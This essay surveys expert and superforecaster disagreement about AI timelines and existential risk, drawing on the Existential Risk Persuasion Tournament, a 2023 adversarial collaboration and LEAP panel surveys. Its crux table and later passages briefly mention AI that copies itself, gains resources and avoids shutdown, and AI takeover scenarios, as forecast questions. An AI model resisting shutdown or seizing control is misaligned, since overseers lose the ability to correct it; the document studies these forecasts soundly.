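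Disagreement about the pace of AI progress can't account for much of the variance in growth forecasts if forecasters expect even the fastest scenario to have little effect on growth. For example, if an economist expects rapid AI progress to add one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 10% to 30% should raise her growth forecast by only 0.2 points.

A working paper from the Anthropic Institute (Jones, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which economic growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. For someone who believed that rapid AI progress meant growth of 15% instead of 2.5%, a 20-point change in its probability would change expected growth by 2.5 percentage points. An argument about timelines that seems minor to the median economist would be very important to that person.

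The 15% and the economists' 3.3% are growth rates for different scenarios, though. In Jones and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI already performs almost half of today's cognitive work. Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario mostly describes what AI can do, so forecasters have to judge how quickly employers will use it. An economist who thinks adoption takes decades might expect very fast growth in the first scenario and still forecast 3.3% in the second. To find out whether the two groups disagree about economics or only about how soon companies will hand work over to AI, researchers could ask both how fast the economy would grow if AI performed half of today's cognitive work in 2030.

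## Do forecasters agree more after arguing?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice paid people to argue at length about the danger of AI, and both times the two sides finished nearly as far apart as they had started. Both games were mainly about catastrophes, but the first also included questions about AGI dates.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the largest game of this kind. Its 169 players were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some on AI and others on nuclear war, disease or threats to humanity in general. Over four stages, they first made private forecasts and later worked in teams that mixed superforecasters with experts. Each team summarised its members' arguments in writing.

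The institute rewarded accuracy, using reciprocal scoring for questions that would take decades to resolve. It also gave prizes for good written arguments. Persuasive arguments can be wrong, so the organisers wanted to reward arguments that made other players' forecasts more accurate.

By the end, the superforecasters' median date for a system that passes the tournament's four tests was 2060, against 2046 for the AI specialists. Hadshar doesn't give the medians from before the discussion, but reports how the spread of dates changed. The standard deviation fell by 38% among superforecasters and rose by 35% among AI specialists. On whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, it fell by 42% among superforecasters and roughly tripled among AI specialists. Only nine specialists answered the first question and five the second, so one person's change of mind could explain either rise. The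 superforecasters were a larger group, and they came to agree more with one another, but their final median was 14 years later than the specialists'.

The teams' summaries help explain why. Some players argued that a war could speed up AGI by starting an arms race, and others that it could slow research. Some cited impressive recent progress, and others replied that this gave too much weight to the recent past. Players could find all of these points reasonable and still not know how many years to add to their forecasts or subtract from them.

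The groups disagreed more about AI's dangers. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe (the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years) and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few players changed their minds, even among the most active.

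### A second attempt

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes several critics who thought the tournament hadn't given argument a fair chance. Scott Alexander suspected that many players were new to the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb it while discussing a dozen other questions. Damien Laird wrote that his team became less active as the tournament went on. Another player, Peter McCluskey, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent progress was hype, and was unprepared to argue with them.

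In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe and 11 who were concerned that it would. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the first tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended or approved many of them. Their inclusion addressed the complaint that nobody able to make the case for concern had taken part.

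This time the players discussed only AI. The sceptics read a series of essays arguing that AI could transform the world this century, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks each player had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. Moderators ran most of the calls and stepped in when online arguments became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned player spent 31.

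Players forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

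The two groups' medians moved about five points closer, almost entirely because six of the 11 concerned players lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six credited the way governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4, which had come out two weeks before the study began. One gave no reason, and another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of catastrophe. Only the sixth cited something that sounds like an argument from the debate, about how often other species have died out since humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

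So argument may explain very little of even this small change. The study couldn't measure argument's effect because it had no comparison group that followed the same news for two months without debating.

The sides also forecast whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period this century. The median forecast was 32% among concerned players and 1% among sceptics, so they disagreed about more than whether a few people could survive somewhere remote.

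### Looking for a question that would settle it

The players and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The players spent about ten minutes each on the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four longer questions, one of which ran to 2070. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. These are the medians for five of the questions:

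| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptical | Catastrophe if it happens, concerned | Catastrophe if it happens, sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the danger | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
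| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

The first question would do the most to bring the sides together. It asks whether METR or a similar organisation will conclude that leading models have these abilities outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned player, and for 49 of the 121 pairs, some version of this question would reduce disagreement the most.

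They work through the effect on one pair, to whom they give the names Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael puts it at 22.9%. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, leaving them about 30.3 points apart. If evaluators don't, Yael would drop to 19.4%, leaving them 19.2 points apart. Blake gives the discovery a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combine into 22%. The expected gap is then

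0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points,

about one point less than the original 22.7. On the researchers' own logarithmic measure, the question removes about 5% of the pair's disagreement.

Even that point depends on whose probability they use. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points with Yael's 31.5% but drops to about 20.9 with Blake's 15%.

The sceptics' low starting point also limits how much they can expect to move. Somebody at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later being at 1% or above, because a higher chance would put the average of her possible future estimates above 0.1%. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, but the median sceptic gave that discovery only a 1% chance.

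A single question can sometimes resolve most of a large disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests this is unlikely, because if such a question existed, people would already disagree less, but the full report has a counterexample. Alice gives AI extinction a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree almost entirely about whether AI will transform the economy by then, so finding out would remove nearly all of the gap. The real forecasters found no such question because they also disagreed about what each event would mean.

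The median concerned player gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Every concerned player's forecast was higher than every sceptic's. But of all 22 players, ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took the growth as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others took it as a sign that such AI existed. Two players could therefore agree on when AI will transform the economy and be no closer to agreeing on whether it is dangerous.

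The 5% figure applies to one question at a time. The players never said what they would think if several surprising things happened, so events before 2030 could together close much more of the gap.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer on some longer-term questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned player gave 88%. This milestone is close to many definitions of AGI.

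At one player's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes. It included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human well-being, with AI as the cause. These were the median chances that at least one of them would happen:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
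| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each is a separate median.)

Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome and the sceptics 30%. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview, Karger concludes that both groups are worried about AI but disagree strongly about when to worry. Their forecasts of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future fit this conclusion. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, though three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

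The sceptics expected a long wait between very capable AI and AI that runs the world, because they thought a long tail of tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robotics would progress slowly. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI this century but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

But timing explains only part of the new agreement, because the question had changed too. The concerned group's forecast for existential catastrophe before 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes by the same deadline, it was less than five times theirs, although the gap in percentage points grew from 20 to 27. When two forecasters both say 35% for the next thousand years, one may be picturing extinction and the other a long period of misery that people survive. Nobody has shown any skill at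 forecasting the year 3023, so similar numbers for it are weak evidence of a shared view.

### Did they understand each other?

The second study makes poor engagement, the easiest explanation for the first tournament's result, much less convincing. At the end, players named the three best arguments on each side. The concerned players' account of the sceptical case mostly matched the sceptics' own, and vice versa. Both groups said, for instance, that sceptics think it is hard to kill everyone and that much of the case for alarm is theoretical. The clearest mismatch was over the argument that even unlikely disasters call for caution. Sceptics attributed it to the concerned players, who seldom listed it among their best arguments.

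Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that critics can always say people didn't engage well enough, and that he has seen no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. He is right that critics can always raise this objection, but nobody has tried 1,000 hours, and listing an argument takes less understanding than seeing why a thoughtful person finds it compelling. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that deeper understanding may take longer. The typical concerned player also spent less than half as long on the project as the typical sceptic. Three of the 11 concerned players said they were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group.

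A reader of Astral Codex Ten offered another reason not to expect debate to change forecasts much. Good forecasters are skilled at finding the best arguments on each side, so they have probably encountered the important ones before the debate starts. If they have already taken an argument into account, hearing it again shouldn't change their forecasts.

### Players chosen because they disagreed

The same reader objected that the second study's result was mostly a selection effect, because the most sceptical forecasters and the most worried safety researchers are unlikely to change their views by arguing with each other.

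Selection widened the gap at the start. The organisers wanted concerned players who put existential catastrophe above 10%, while the first tournament's AI experts had a median of 3% for extinction. They selected less strongly on the other side, where they required a forecast below 1% for extinction and the typical superforecaster had already given 0.38%. People with extreme views may also be more attached to them, which would make this group harder to persuade than a random one.

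The superforecasters and experts in the first tournament hardly converged either. Selection for extreme views can't explain this, because the organisers recruited both groups without requiring them to hold a particular opinion about AI.

One of the sceptics also replied on Astral Codex Ten that readers had misunderstood his group. He wrote that the sceptics broadly agreed that the problem was neglected and that even a risk of 0.1% to 1% was frighteningly high. Another sceptic had argued during the study that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity just as they would to a 25% chance. By that standard, the players disagreed less about policy than one would expect from their forecasts.

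### Who has to prove what

The two sides placed the burden of proof differently. Sceptics saw extinction as the end of a long chain of events in which somebody builds an extremely capable AI, it acquires harmful goals, people fail to stop it, and it reaches everyone. Concerned players thought survival required many things to go right, such as solving a hard technical problem while companies and countries compete.

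This choice can produce nearly the whole gap. For example, suppose the sceptic thinks extinction requires ten steps, each with a 50% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of extinction is then 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Suppose the other player thinks survival requires ten things to go right, each with a 97% chance. The chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Neither player has made an arithmetic mistake, and each could find every number on the other's list fairly reasonable. They would do better to argue about whether one failure is really enough to cause extinction, and whether the sceptic's ten steps tend to happen together.

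The sides also trusted different kinds of evidence. Concerned players gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted to see an AI do something dangerous. If experts chosen by the concerned side agreed that somebody had a theoretical solution for aligning AI with human intentions, the median concerned player's forecast would fall to 2%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change.

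### How fast the world changes

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the dispute to views that have little to do with AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes catastrophe this century look very unlikely. The concerned players started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, including the large mammals that disappeared from most continents. That history makes catastrophe look like the normal result of meeting a more intelligent rival. Learning more about language models won't help the players decide which history to use.

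Karger thinks the second study gives more support to this explanation and to different expectations about the long run than to poor engagement or different expectations for the next few years. He adds that in the first tournament people's views of different dangers were correlated, as they would be if some people saw the world as more fragile. A general outlook can't be the only cause, though, because the gap between experts and superforecasters was much larger for AI than for nuclear weapons or disease.

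The Forecasting Research Institute also wonders whether personality contributes to the disagreement, since the sceptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question. With only 22 players, this is weak evidence.

### Honest disagreement and empty agreement

Two honest players can see the same evidence, judge it the same way and end up further apart. Suppose Ana starts with a 50% chance that advanced AI will be dangerous and Ben with 1%. Both then learn something they consider four times as likely if it is dangerous. Ana's odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%, and Ben's go from 1:99 to 4:99, or about 4%. Both responded correctly, but the gap between them grew from 49 percentage points to 76. Five independent pieces of evidence this strong would mostly close the gap, leaving Ana at 99.9% and Ben at 91%, but a debate about 2100 can't supply evidence of that strength.

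In 1976, Robert Aumann published a theorem showing that two perfectly rational people can't continue to disagree if they begin with the same assumptions and each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Players who still disagree after 80 hours must therefore have started from different assumptions or be less than perfectly rational, perhaps by giving too little weight to the other side's opinion, though the theorem can't be used to tell who is wrong.

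The players gave the other side's opinion little weight. For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question wouldn't change their own estimates at all if three of the five named safety researchers halved theirs. Neither side had an obvious reason to defer, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Players who wanted to compromise would also have had to choose a method, since the plain average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 1.7%.

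The superforecasters' AGI dates moved closer together during the first tournament, but the narrower spread alone doesn't show why. They may have shared good evidence, copied confident teammates, used their colleagues' numbers to do better under reciprocal scoring, or some combination of these. Organisers could learn more by having some players read the arguments without seeing anyone's forecast, then checking whether they change their own forecasts as much as players who see both.

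### Changing minds without a debate

LEAP's panelists write out their reasons but don't argue in teams, so their changes over time give a rough idea of how far forecasters move without a structured debate. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them in summer 2025, and again in spring 2026, how important AI would be by 2040. They used a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panelists spread their probability over the levels, and the institute calculated the average level each of them expected. These are the means for people who answered both times:

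| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| American public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by more than half, from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. Both groups raised their forecasts, but the superforecasters raised theirs more, perhaps because they were reacting to the same nine months of AI progress from a more cautious starting point. The public's forecasts hardly changed, so their distance from both groups grew.

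Although the averages rose, most individuals changed their answers little. About 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level.

This doesn't prove that news persuades forecasters better than argument does. LEAP's groups began much closer together than those in the 2023 study, had nine months instead of two, and were judging AI's importance, which someone can rate highly without expecting a disaster. But even in the 2023 study, half of the concerned players who lowered their forecasts gave events outside the debate as their reason.
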